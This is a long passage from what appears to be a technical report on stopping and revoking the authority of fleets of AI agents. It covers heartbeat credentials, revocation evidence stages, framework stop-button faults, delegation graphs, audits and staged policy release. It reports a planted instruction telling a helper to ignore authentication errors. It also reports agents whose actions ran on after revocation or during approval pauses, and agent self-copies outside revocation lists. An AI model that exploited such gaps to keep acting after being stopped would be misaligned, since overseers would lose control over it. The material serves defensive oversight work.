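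Deochake also tested the system with five helpers running on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, using shorter settings with a 20-second limit. After the parent stopped, helpers with ordinary tokens made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds before the test ended. Helpers with heartbeat credentials made 48 calls in the first 11.9 seconds and none after that. Both groups made about four calls a second while active, so the heartbeat group made fewer calls only because it was cut off earlier. In another test, a helper received a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors and carry on. It tried ten more calls, and the tools rejected them all.

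The method also worked through several layers of delegation. In a group of 49 agents on four levels, stopping the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. The tool has to check more signatures for each extra level. A smaller test on three levels took 8.16 seconds, slightly over its calculated limit of 8, so a company should allow a margin.

As on the web, designers must choose between security and availability, because a helper that loses contact with its parent looks the same as one whose parent has stopped. Random losses do little harm. In a simulation where one heartbeat in ten went missing, tools wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. But if heartbeats stop arriving altogether, every helper freezes within about 40 seconds. Deochake suggests giving helpers some heartbeats in advance so they can work through a short interruption. Those heartbeats stay usable after the parent stops,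 however, so 30 seconds' worth can let helpers keep working up to 30 seconds past the usual limit.

Clock errors matter too. If a tool's clock is 30 seconds slow, the limit rises from 40 to 70 seconds.

Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats indefinitely. The company must then tell every tool to stop trusting that key, which is the same delivery problem that CAs have with revoked certificates. Deochake proposes keeping the key in secure hardware. But a hijacked parent that is still running can also keep signing heartbeats until somebody notices and stops it. The example company could have its identity service or the parent's enforcer sign the heartbeats instead, so that the company could stop them without the parent's cooperation.

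### Work that outlasts the credential

A browser checks a website's certificate when it opens a connection, and usually no work continues after the visitor leaves. An agent, however, can start work that continues after the agent itself has stopped. In one of Deochake's examples, helpers push faulty code to a company's servers after the operator has stopped their parent. Heartbeat credentials would block the next push, but a deployment that a helper had already started could continue under the deployment system's own credentials.

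*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) addresses this problem for both delegated authority and tasks that run in the background after an agent has requested them. Suppose an agent schedules a batch of supplier payments for midnight and the company revokes the agent's authority at 10 p.m. If the payment system checked the agent's permission only when it accepted the batch, the payments will still go out. The system should record which agent requested each job and check that agent's authority again just before the job runs.

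## Confirming that a revocation took effect

When a company revokes an agent's authority, the software usually returns a message such as "revocation successful". This only means that a server accepted the request, and some enforcers may still be allowing the agent's calls. Jobs the agent started earlier may also still be running. To confirm that the revocation took effect, the company needs evidence from the enforcers and from the files, databases and services the agent could change.

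### Six stages from decision to effect

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six stages. In the paper's system, an issuer records the revocation and sends it to receivers, and each receiver passes it to several tool gateways, which act as the enforcers.

| Stage | What has happened | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | An entry in the identity service's records |
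| C1 | The sender has queued a signed message | An entry in the queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message | A success code |
| C3 | The receiver has checked the message and saved it | A record on the receiver's disk |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun to deny the revoked calls | A receipt from each gateway |
| C5 | No revoked call has taken effect during a set period | The contents of the files and databases |

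They count a revocation as complete only when the evidence establishes C0, C4 and C5. The stages in between are mainly useful for locating a fault. For example, if a receiver has saved the message but none of its gateways has sent a receipt, the fault is probably between the receiver and the gateways.

Evidence that ends at C3 cannot show whether a revocation is complete, because two revocations can have identical records up to C3 and different outcomes. In one, every gateway installs the denial. In the other, the connection to one gateway fails, and that gateway lets a revoked call through. An observer who has only these records must give the same answer in both cases, so either "complete" or "incomplete" would be wrong in one of them.

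The proof has an exception for systems with a stronger guarantee. If every gateway blocks an agent once its permission is ten minutes old, as with heartbeat credentials, the company can wait ten minutes instead of collecting receipts, but it has to be sure that the gateways fail closed.

Receipts from every gateway are not enough either, since a gateway can install a denial and still let a call through, perhaps because of a bug. Liu, Yu and Zhang compared three rules for confirming a revocation on eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. Accepting C3 as proof of completion wrongly passed all seven of the others, accepting C4 wrongly passed five, and requiring C5 as well wrongly passed none. They designed the cases to include such faults, so the counts are not error rates for real systems.

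Stage C5 covers only the gateways, calls and period that somebody has listed. If the period ends at 11 p.m., the stage does not cover a payment scheduled for midnight.

### Shared Signals and CAEP

Many companies can use existing standards to deliver a revocation. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) describes how one system, such as a company's identity service, sends signed security events to another, such as its payroll software. The sender can push each event as it happens, or the receiver can poll for new ones.

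*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events, which include the end of a session, a change to a credential, a change to what a token permits, and a device no longer complying with company rules. CAEP covers "human or robotic users", so a company can use it for agents. The OpenID Foundation has finalised the specifications and lists Apple, IBM and Okta among their adopters.

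The standards cover delivery and leave enforcement to the receiver. Under the Shared Signals Framework, each deployment can treat an event as informative or as requiring action, so a payroll system could log a "session revoked" event, leave the session open and still comply. Events can also be lost, because the sender should keep new events for later while a stream is paused but may drop some, and it keeps none while a stream is disabled.

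A receiver that has received no events for a while can request a verification event to test the stream. If the event arrives and the receiver acknowledges it, this confirms to both sides that delivery and signature checking work. The test doesn't show whether the gateways behind the receiver apply the events it receives.

Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber's *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (draft, July 2026) sets minimum requirements for compatible products, but it does not require a receipt confirming enforcement. A product needs to support only one of three uses: ending sessions, reporting credential changes or reporting device compliance. A buyer should therefore ask which events a "CAEP-compatible" product handles and what it does on receiving each one.

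CAEP events can include the time of the revocation. If each enforcer also records when it applied the event, the company can calculate its revocation latency.

### Cutting off one receiver

Liu, Yu and Zhang built a system on 16 cloud machines to test what happens when delivery succeeds but enforcement fails. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent CAEP events to two receivers, A and B, and each receiver served four of the eight gateways. They prepared 225 calls, each of which would create a file or add a row to a database, and assigned 113 to A's gateways and 112 to B's.

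They then created a fault called selective non-delivery, in which a revocation reaches some gateways but not others while everything else works normally. A firewall rule on receiver B blocked its messages to its four gateways. B could still receive and save revocations, and its gateways could still receive calls and reach the files and the database.

Each block of the experiment included a revocation with normal delivery, one with B cut off from its gateways, and a recovery phase after the researchers removed the firewall rule. They ran 30 blocks, alternating the order of the normal and faulty deliveries, then repeated all 30 on a second set of 16 machines. Every block gave the same result:

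| Condition | Receiver B's reply to Keycloak | Receipts from B's gateways | Revoked calls that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | Success | 4 of 4 | 0 of 225 |
| B cut off from its gateways | Success | 0 of 4 | 112 of 225 |
| Connection restored | Already acknowledged | 4 of 4 | 0 of 225 |

The important result is that Keycloak recorded a successful delivery while four gateways went on allowing every revoked call. The 112 calls are 49.78% of the total, but this is not an estimate of how often revocations fail in practice, because the researchers decided in advance to assign 112 calls to B's gateways. If B had served one gateway instead of four, about 28 calls would have taken effect. The 60 identical blocks show that the fault works the same way every time, but not how common it is.

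The researchers got the same result on a single machine with two copies of Open Policy Agent as the enforcers. When they cut off the copy that controlled file access, all 112 file calls took effect and the other copy blocked all 113 database calls.

These calls came from a fixed list, whereas a real agent may change its behaviour after a refusal. In another test, an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model, attempted ten file and database tasks twice under each condition. The researchers revoked its authority after its first tool call and let it choose what to do next.

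| | Gateways received the revocation | Gateways did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with further calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31, all blocked | 344, all allowed |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The agent made far fewer calls after a refusal, partly because it often gave up, so the numbers of calls are not directly comparable. The number of changes, 145 against none, is the better measure. These changes were real, but most came from unsuccessful attempts at a task, since the agent passed the benchmark's own check in only 4 of 60 runs.

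### A repair that missed its cost target

A second delivery path can repair this kind of failure, but it requires more messages. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, Liu, Yu and Zhang blocked the path to some of the gateways and compared two methods. The first pushed each revocation directly and used an independent repair path for gateways that missed it. The second had gateways poll a signed log of revocations. The researchers set a limit of 8.1 messages per gateway before they began.

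| Gateways cut off | Method | Revoked calls allowed, per gateway | Messages per gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Push with repair | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 20% | Polling a log | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | Push with repair | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| 50% | Polling a log | 50.5 | 6.0 |

With half the gateways cut off, push with repair exceeded the limit, so the researchers counted it as a failure. Few companies would mind the extra messages, though. At 9.5 messages each, 2,000 enforcers would account for 19,000 messages, and push with repair would prevent nearly 98,000 more revoked calls than polling.

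The repair has to begin when a gateway's receipt is missing. In the tests with Keycloak, an event was no longer waiting for delivery once a receiver had acknowledged it, so polling later would not have recovered it. A company can avoid losing a revocation this way by keeping it marked as pending until every gateway has confirmed it.

### Jobs that are already in the queue

A queued job can still run after a revocation, as with the supplier payments scheduled for midnight, even when the company has good reason to think the agent has stopped. Suppose the company shuts down a finance agent. The task service acknowledges the cancellation, the identity service revokes the agent's token, and the agent's process exits. A worker program on another machine then takes the agent's payment job from a queue and sends it to the bank.

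All three results were accurate. A cancellation is usually only a request to stop, the queue had accepted the job before the token became invalid, and the worker did not depend on the agent's process. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* uses a similar example to introduce a stricter test, root-scoped quiescence. A root is an original grant of authority, such as the finance department's permission to pay suppliers. It is quiescent when nothing that depends on it, including jobs, credentials and messages in transit, can cause a new effect.

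The paper's authors, Zhu and Wang, establish this in five steps:

1. The company permanently records that the grant has ended, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. They call this the cut.
2. Every system that can cause an effect, such as the bank gateway, installs a fence. From then on it refuses any action that relies on the old grant.
3. Each system accounts for work it accepted before its fence, including work that arrived between the cut and the fence.
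4. The company matches every message sent between systems with a record that it arrived, expired or met a refusal.
5. A separate program combines the reports and gives a verdict.

The fourth step catches a job that is between two queues. The sending system may check its queue just after the job leaves, and the receiving system may check just before the job arrives, so both would correctly report an empty queue.

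There are three possible verdicts. "Quiescent" means the evidence accounts for everything on the company's list. "Not quiescent" means there is evidence of a live job or a forbidden effect. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory, and waiting alone cannot change this verdict to "quiescent".

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 17 cases. In some, a separate worker process held a job it had accepted before the shutdown. The job took effect in both cases with only a cancellation, and it also took effect after a cut without a fence. With a cut and a fence, the system refused the job in both cases. It also refused the job after a restart and when a second process had started from an old copy of the records. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide a fault.

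They ran all of this on local programs, without a real bank, cloud service or queue provider. The guarantee also depends on a complete list of the systems that can act on the old grant. As Zhu and Wang point out in their work on self-modifying agents, that list must include any copies the agent has made of itself, which may be offline at the time. If an outside service cannot install a fence or report its pending work, the verdict is indeterminate. A quiescent root also does not reverse a payment that the bank had already accepted.

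### What a stop button stops

Many developers build agents with a framework, a software library that handles tool calls, approvals and cancellation. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether stop controls prevent further actions in six frameworks: LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The basic tests used small scripted workflows without a language model, so the results reflect how the frameworks behave, not what a model chooses to do.

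| Fault | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| An action goes ahead while the run waits for a person's approval | All five frameworks that ask for approval before an action |
| An action completes after the framework reports a cancellation | All six, depending on how the developer wrote the tool |
| An action completes after a timeout | Three. In CrewAI, the timeout error appeared only after the action had finished. |
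| An action happens twice when a paused run resumes | Both versions of LangGraph |

CrewAI is missing from the first row because it asks for a person's review only after a tool has run.

The approval fault occurs when an agent proposes several actions at once. For example, it might propose closing a supplier's account, which needs approval, and emailing the supplier about the closure. The developer expects both actions to wait for the manager's decision, but the framework pauses only the closure and sends the email. If the manager rejects the request, the supplier has already been told that the account is closing.

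Cancellation can fail because a tool keeps running on a separate thread after the run that called it has ended. In three of the Python frameworks, Khan found that an interruptible tool stopped cleanly, while one that did the same job on a worker thread kept running. An operator who presses "cancel" has no easy way to tell which kind is running.

Khan also ran four language models through a LangGraph workflow that paused for approval on one branch while the risky action was on another. The action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. Out of 300 runs per model, this happened in 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. It happened every time a model proposed the risky action together with another action.

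These are older models, and Khan chose three tasks that were likely to trigger the fault. On an ordinary customer-service benchmark, the models mostly made changes one at a time. The 215 runs therefore don't show how often the fault occurs in normal use. But the safety of a framework with this fault depends on the model's behavior, which can change with the next model. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, including cancelled work that ran to completion. None described an action taking effect while somebody was deciding whether to approve it, though a user might never notice that.

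Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that holds each action until someone approves it and refuses actions from cancelled runs. With the gate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs, and the gate added about a millisecond to each write. Like any enforcer, it works only if every action passes through it. A company that already has enforcers should rely on them to stop an agent and treat the framework's button as a convenience.

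Stopping a whole fleet through its frameworks would also be slow. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls that frameworks and protocols offer operators. Agent2Agent, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, has a command to cancel a single task, though "success is not guaranteed", and no command to cancel them all. CrewAI has time limits but no stop command.

A revocation also has to cover requests that are waiting for approval. Otherwise, a manager might return from a meeting at 10:20 and approve a payment proposed by an agent that the company stopped at 10:00. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the programs that run models as agents, requires a stop to prevent new tool calls, withdraw open approval requests, and stop the agent's helpers. It also requires the program to tell the model truthfully what happened. One fault it lists is later reporting a stop to the model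 as a person's refusal.

### Agents with authority from two sources

Before checking whether a revocation worked, the company has to know which agents should have lost authority. This is harder when an agent has two sources, like the invoice reader that both the finance and audit departments had authorised. *VERA* gives an exact rule for such cases. Draw every agent as a point and every delegation as an arrow, with the original grants as the starting points. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it. If G is the whole graph and R is the set of withdrawn delegations, then

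agents that lose authority = reach(G) − reach(G without R)

where "reach" means all the agents that some path reaches.

The simpler rule of revoking every agent downstream of the withdrawn delegation would stop the invoice reader while audit still needs it. Revoking only the agents in the company's own registry is also simpler, but it would miss a supplier's agent whose authority came entirely from finance.

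The researchers compared these rules on 1,960 withdrawals from LangGraph workflows they had built. In the 320 cases where an agent had another valid source of authority, VERA's rule always preserved that authority and the downstream rule always removed it. The own-registry rule missed agents in all 880 cases where the effects extended to another organisation. In a separate test on random graphs, the researchers withdrew two to four delegations together. Working out each withdrawal separately and combining the results missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

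For a graph of 2,000 agents, the calculation took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the signed evidence took just under half a second. An enforcer does this when a revocation arrives, so individual tool calls don't have to wait for it.

VERA's rule applies when either source of authority is sufficient by itself. If the company requires approval from both departments, losing one approval should stop the agent, and the rule would give the wrong answer. VERA also relies on other systems to deliver revocations, so its answer is correct only for those that have reached the program doing the calculation.

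The invoice reader may keep its authority through audit's grant and still have unfinished work for finance. Zhu and Wang let that work continue only if the system authorises it again under audit's current grant, without expanding what the job may do. Otherwise, the agent could use audit's grant to complete jobs that finance had cancelled.

### A procedure for auditors

Suppose the company bans payroll writes at 10:00, and an auditor wants to know by 11:00 whether the ban has taken effect. The auditor can proceed as follows:

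1. Fix the list. Before looking at any results, write down every enforcer that could allow a payroll write, every queue or scheduler that could hold one, and the time at which the check will end. The company's registry is a starting point, but the auditor should add agents found in the inventory of unregistered software. Nobody should remove an enforcer from the list because it fails to answer.
2. Collect receipts. Each enforcer should send a signed receipt with its own name, the version of the rules it is applying and the time it began. A receipt from a relay server does not count for the enforcers behind it. The monitor that Liu, Yu and Zhang built took 3.8 seconds to store receipts from 1,024 gateways, so a fleet of 2,000 should not cause much delay.
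3. Try forbidden calls. Send a write through each enforcer to a test record that has the payroll label but contains no real employee's data. Try other routes as well, such as a script and a job that was already in a queue at 10:00.
4. Inspect the effects. Read the payroll database's own record of changes since 10:00 and look for both test writes and real ones. An enforcer's log is weaker evidence, because a faulty enforcer may also keep a faulty log.
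5. Report unknowns as unknown. A missing receipt, an unreadable log or an outside service that cannot list its pending jobs is a gap in the evidence, and the report should name it.

Testing only a sample in step 3 can easily miss a small group of faulty enforcers. If ten of the 2,000 enforcers still have the old rules, a random sample of 100 will miss all ten about 60% of the time. Faults may also cluster, as they did behind receiver B, so a sample should include enforcers behind every relay server.

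The revocation latency is the time from 10:00 until the last enforcer on the list began to apply the ban. If one enforcer has not replied, the latency is unknown, even if the other 1,999 applied the ban within a minute.

The results at 11:00 might look like this:

| Evidence | Enforcers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt received, test write blocked, no forbidden change in the database | 1,991 | Confirmed from the time of the test until 11:00 |
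| Receipt received, test not completed | 4 | Unknown |
| No receipt and no reply | 4 | Unknown |
| Test write succeeded at 10:40, receipt arrived at 10:45 | 1 | Failed |

The last enforcer stays in the "failed" row even though its receipt eventually arrived. Liu, Yu and Zhang apply the same rule in their monitor, where a late receipt cannot erase a recorded violation. The auditor should search the database for any real payroll changes that this enforcer allowed before 10:45.

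The agents beside the eight unknown enforcers can together make 57,600 calls an hour, even though a dashboard might summarise these results as "99.6% complete". The company should block those agents at the payroll database while it investigates, then repeat the test writes to check that the block works.

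## Preventing the centre from breaking or misusing the fleet

Enforcers that apply new orders within a minute will apply bad orders just as quickly. Even when the delivery channel works perfectly, a bad order can harm the fleet if someone at the centre signs a mistaken policy, an attacker takes over the policy authority, or an authorised person gives an order they have no right to give. The signature can be valid in all of these cases, so checking a policy bundle's origin does not help.

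### Why slower delivery is a poor remedy

Faster delivery shortens revocation latency, but it also spreads a mistake to more agents before anyone notices. Suppose the example company publishes a faulty rule and withdraws it ten minutes later. About 333 of the 2,000 enforcers load the rule if they poll once an hour, and all of them do if they poll every 60 seconds.

Hourly polling delays the correction too. Each of the 333 enforcers applies the faulty rule for an hour, until its next poll, while under 60-second polling each of the 2,000 applies it for ten minutes. The total is 20,000 agent-minutes in both cases. If polls are evenly spread, then on average

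agent-minutes under a faulty rule = number of agents × minutes until withdrawal

The polling interval doesn't affect this total as long as the enforcers can still receive the correction. If the rule breaks the enforcer or does its damage immediately, the harm depends on how many enforcers loaded it, and 333 broken machines are much better than 2,000. The company can both correct bad rules quickly and limit how many enforcers load them by keeping the channel fast and sending each new policy to a few agents first.

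### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. Like an enforcer, it applies rules it receives from a centre. On 19 July 2024, a new set of these rules crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft estimate that GeekWire reported. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran airlines and other critical services.

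CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule that the company added in February. These rules could compare activity on the computer with 21 input values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because every early rule of this type had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor didn't have to read that value. One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific value there. When the sensor tried to read it, it went past the end of the list in memory. This crashed Windows because part of the sensor runs in the operating system's kernel.

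Several checks could have caught this. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with the wildcard. The program that validated new rules passed the faulty one because it assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. The sensor did not check the length of the list before reading from it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) adds that the company relied on a stress test from March, the validator, and the success of four earlier releases.

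CrowdStrike also released the detection rules to everyone at once. It released new sensor code gradually, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it treated detection rules as data and exempted them from this process. CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reports that such updates went out 10 to 12 times a day. A policy bundle is also data, and a designer could easily make the same exception for it.

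The faulty rules were live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Withdrawing them protected computers that had not yet connected but did not repair those that had crashed. The rules file was already on their disks, and the sensor starts early when Windows boots, so a computer could crash again before it received the correction. Staff had to start affected machines in safe mode and delete the file. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online, within the normal weekly variation.

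CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch, made the sensor check the list's length, and began testing every new rule, using a specific value in each field. It now sends rules to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, waiting after each step. SecurityWeek reports that a CrowdStrike executive told Congress this lets the company withdraw a faulty rule before it reaches more customers. Customers can also choose when and where they receive updates. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* describes another addition, a sensor that detects repeated crashes and automatically switches the machine to a safe mode.

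An enforcer could recover from a faulty bundle in a similar way, by returning to its last working bundle after several crashes. But an attacker who could crash the enforcer might use this to undo a new ban. The enforcer should therefore keep blocking risky calls until it has contacted the centre again.

### A release procedure for policy

The example company can check a new bundle in five steps:

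1. Replay recorded actions. Run the new bundle on calls from previous days and list every decision that differs from the current bundle's. If each check takes a millisecond, a full day's 346 million calls take 96 hours of computing, or one hour on 96 processors.
2. Run it in report-only mode. Each enforcer applies the old bundle but also evaluates the new one and records what it would have decided.
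3. Release it in stages, starting with a small group that includes every important kind of agent.
4. Watch refusal rates. Compare the agents that have the new bundle with similar agents that still have the old one, since normal rates change through the day.
5. Stop automatically. If the difference passes a limit set in advance, the central monitor restores the old rules without waiting for a person.

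Microsoft's proposal for signed bundles includes some of the tools for this. Staff could use a planned interface to replay actions against a bundle and compare two versions of it. The enforcer would also record the bundle's content hash with each decision, so staff could trace a rise in refusals to a particular version.

If the company leaves message contents out of its logs for privacy, it cannot use replay to test a rule about those contents. Replay also cannot show how agents would respond to a new rule, because the logs record what they did under the old ones, and an agent may try something different after a refusal. Report-only mode solves the first problem, because the enforcer can examine message contents without storing them, but it does not solve the second.

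Consider again the compliance firm's ban on messages with nine-digit numbers, which also blocks the company's invoices. Suppose the company skips report-only mode and starts enforcing the rule on this schedule:

| Stage | Agents under the new rule | Shortest time | Calls checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test group | 20 | 30 minutes | 72,000 |
| Early group | 200 | 1 hour | 1.44 million |
| Half the fleet | 1,000 | 2 hours | 14.4 million |
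| Whole fleet | 2,000 | No limit | All |

The 20 agents in the test group make 2,400 calls a minute. If enforcers normally refuse 0.1% of calls, there will be two or three refusals a minute. If 1% of calls send invoices, the new rule adds 24 refusals a minute. A limit of 12 refusals a minute would stop the release almost immediately. A blocked agent may retry, so refusals tend to come in clusters, and the monitor should also count how many different agents were refused.

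If the monitor withdraws the rule after two minutes, the rule will have blocked 48 invoices. If the company had released it to the whole fleet, it would have blocked 4,800 invoices in the same two minutes, and about 187,000 if it had stayed live for 78 minutes, as CrowdStrike's update did.

This works only if some agents in the test group send invoices. If only 40 of the 2,000 agents send them, a random group of 20 will include none of those 40 about two-thirds of the time. The company should therefore deliberately include some of them, even if this makes the group less representative of the fleet.

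Refusal rates also don't reveal a permission that is too broad. If someone accidentally drops the payroll ban from a new bundle, refusals fall slightly or stay the same. The enforcer should therefore keep checking calls against the old bundle during the release and report any that the old rules would have blocked but the new ones allow. For most tools, a few unexpected cases might justify an investigation, but one unexpected payroll write should stop the release.

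Restoring the old rules takes some preparation. Enforcers protected against rollback attacks reject older version numbers, so the company cannot withdraw version 43 by sending version 42 again. It has to publish version 44 with version 42's contents. If signing requires two people and offline keys, those people should sign version 44 before the release of version 43 begins. They should also store it securely, because anyone who could publish it early could cancel a new ban introduced in version 43.

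Some products do not yet allow staged release. Anthropic states that rules set in Claude Code's web console apply to everyone in the organisation and that "per-group configurations are not yet supported". This limit remains in the documentation covering version 2.1.260. Anthropic recommends testing on a single machine, which would probably not reveal a problem that affects only invoices. A company can instead use device management to assign rules to groups of computers, but the console's rules will displace them unless the company leaves the console's rules empty or turns on merging.

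### A faster route for emergency prohibitions

The schedule above takes three and a half hours to cover the fleet, so emergency bans need a faster route than ordinary changes. If the company used the schedule to ban payroll writes during an attack, and those writes made up 0.1% of calls, agents that had not yet received the ban would make about 34,500 forbidden calls. If the company skipped the stages and agents polled every 60 seconds, they would make 120.

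New permissions can usually wait, because a delay only leaves agents with the limits they already had. If a mistaken permission arrives quickly, an agent may send a payment that the company cannot recover. A new prohibition, by contrast, cannot directly authorise anything under deny-overrides.

An emergency ban can still do serious harm. CrowdStrike's protective update crashed millions of machines. If the nine-digit rule went to the whole fleet as an emergency ban, it would block 24,000 invoices in ten minutes. A ban can even let harmful actions through, for example by stopping a fraud-checking agent from placing holds on suspicious payments.

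These examples do not remove the case for a fast route. If a blocked invoice and a forbidden call cost the company the same, the figures above favour speed even when half of all emergency bans are mistakes. But the company should make the route narrow:

- Staff choose from prohibitions that they have written and tested in advance, and fill in only the tool, data label or agents involved.
- The ban goes to the 20-agent test group for one minute before it goes to everyone. This allows about 240 more forbidden calls, but might reveal a crash before it spreads.
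- The ban expires after a few hours unless staff confirm it through the normal procedure. The system warns them beforehand, because an attack could resume when the ban ends.
- The ban, like the degraded mode, always leaves the enforcer able to contact the centre.

Lifting an emergency ban early restores a permission, so it should follow the normal stages unless the ban itself is causing the harm.

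### An attack through the management console

Testing and staged release protect against honest mistakes, but an attacker who controls the centre can skip them. On 11 March 2026, attackers struck the US medical technology company Stryker through its device-management system, Microsoft Intune. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they gained administrator access and wiped thousands of company devices. The US Justice Department linked Handala, the online persona that claimed the attack, to Iran's intelligence ministry.

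Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) describe disruption to ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Late shipments of personalised implants delayed some patients' operations. The company first reported that it had found no malware. On 23 March, it corrected this, saying that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, though the file could not spread. In May, Stryker's *Form 10-Q* (2026) described the incident as material and named idle production time as the main reason gross profit fell from 63.8% to 63.3% of sales. By then, the company had restored its ordering and distribution systems but was still investigating the incident.

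According to a source cited by KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the attackers sent a remote wipe command to all connected devices. Remote wipe is a legitimate and useful command, and Intune delivered it as designed. A slow connection would have helped the defenders here, although it is a weakness when a company wants to wipe one stolen laptop.

A week after the attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) published advice with contributions from Microsoft and Stryker. It recommends limiting which actions each administrator can take and on which devices, using sign-in methods that resist phishing, and requiring a second administrator to approve sensitive actions such as wiping devices. Changes to administrators' permissions should also require a second approval, since otherwise an attacker with one account might be able to remove the limits first.

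Attackers may also reach a company through the supplier of its management software. In October, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) reported that a state-backed group had used an AI agent system to speed up such an attack through the supplier ConnectWise.

### Dividing and limiting the centre's power

A second approval gives more protection if every enforcer checks for it, by requiring two signatures on each bundle, than if only the management server does. An attacker who controls the server can skip the server's check but not the enforcers' checks. Each signer's offline device should display the changes and the replay results, because a second signer who cannot see what has changed adds little protection.

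Getting signatures from two people with offline keys may take too long in an emergency. The company can give its emergency service an online key that can add prohibitions but not permissions, and require two offline signatures for everything else. Microsoft's proposed trust root could express this through its limits on each publisher. Someone who stole the online key could not allow payroll writes but could still stop much of the fleet, so a prohibition affecting more than, say, 10% of normal calls should need a second signature.

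Revocation needs similar protection. Under Microsoft's design, a publisher's current signing key can revoke the publisher's own bundles, and nobody can withdraw a revocation. A thief with that key could revoke a good bundle, and enforcers that found the revocation would refuse to load the bundle. The publisher would have to issue a new version, signed with a key that the enforcers still trust. The trust root can list a separate recovery key for revoking bundles after a theft, but this does not stop the thief from revoking good ones first.

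The enforcer can also refuse some orders regardless of who signed them. The example company might rule out orders to delete logs, reveal an agent's private key or turn off the enforcer. It could also limit how many agents an order affects at once, but at 100 agents every ten minutes, stopping all 2,000 would take more than three hours. The limit should therefore apply only to actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting agents' memories and files. The centre could still pause every agent immediately, then delete their data a few agents at a time while somebody checks that the order is genuine.

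Ownership is also a useful limit on the centre's power. KrebsOnSecurity quotes a news report in which a Stryker employee said that staff with company email on their personal phones had lost everything on those phones. A company has good reason to remove its email from a former employee's phone but seldom has reason to erase personal data such as family photos, so its management system should not have the power to erase that data.

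These limits work only if the centre can't remove them with another order. Under Microsoft's design, its planned policy interface can't push changes to the trust root into running systems. Those changes go through the company's configuration tools, so an attacker who controlled the tools could still make them. Intune is one such tool, so a company that wants protection against an attack like the one on Stryker should keep the strictest limits somewhere else, such as in a signed software image that a different team controls.

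### Asking the person at the machine

An abusive order can pass all of these checks if the key holders agree to it, if the second signer is afraid to refuse a senior manager, or if a government compels the signers. For example, an executive might order a script that copies private messages from employees' computers. Local consent gives the people affected a chance to see such an order and refuse it.

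Claude Code requires a developer's approval for web console settings that run commands on the computer, redirect network traffic or weaken the sandbox that isolates the agent. If the developer rejects them, Claude Code exits, so the developer can keep the settings off the machine but cannot continue working under the old ones. This stops staff from using the approval prompt to avoid company rules, but it also pressures them to accept.

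Whether a setting needs approval sometimes depends on its value. A value that only turns off usage tracking applies without a prompt, while other values of the same setting require approval. Written instructions for the model no longer need approval, because they do not run commands and the usual permission checks still apply to whatever the agent does. This is reasonable for coding guidelines, but an agent instructed to collect employees' files could do harm using only tools it already has permission to use.

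Approval prompts do not protect unattended agents. In a non-interactive run, Claude Code cannot show the prompt, so it applies the new settings for that run without recding them as approved, and the next interactive session still shows the prompt. Before version 2.1.207, non-interactive runs saved the settings as approved, so the developer never saw a prompt. An interactive session that cannot show the prompt instead keeps the last approved settings.

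Applying settings without approval lets unattended agents keep working under the latest company rules, but a script from a compromised console would then run on every such agent that fetched it, with nobody able to refuse it. A single Owner of the organisation's account can also edit the rules and release them to everyone. An audit log records who made the change and the old and new values, which helps investigators afterwards but does not prevent the harm.

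For a fleet that runs overnight, the company could ask for consent in advance from the person responsible for each group of agents. For example, the head of payroll would sign any change that runs new commands on the payroll agents' machines or gives those agents access to more data. Without that signature, the payroll agents' enforcers would reject the change and continue under the previous rules. Prohibitions would not need a signature, so the security department could still stop the agents overnight.

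## Using the design for organisational and regulatory control

Requiring the head of payroll to sign changes to the payroll agents' rules works only if every enforcer has a record of which rules need that signature. The company therefore has to list who may sign which rules, and a regulator that wants some power over the company's agents needs to be on that list.

### Who may sign which rules

Signing power should follow responsibility for the harm. Kassem and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose policy requires signatures from designated data owners before anyone downloads it. The owners can add further conditions, such as keeping the data inside a secure computing environment and logging every use. The example company could divide its signing powers like this:

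| Change | Who signs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Company-wide prohibition | Two members of the security staff | Until they replace it |
| Emergency prohibition | The emergency service's online key | A few hours |
| Extra prohibition for one department | The head of that department | One year |
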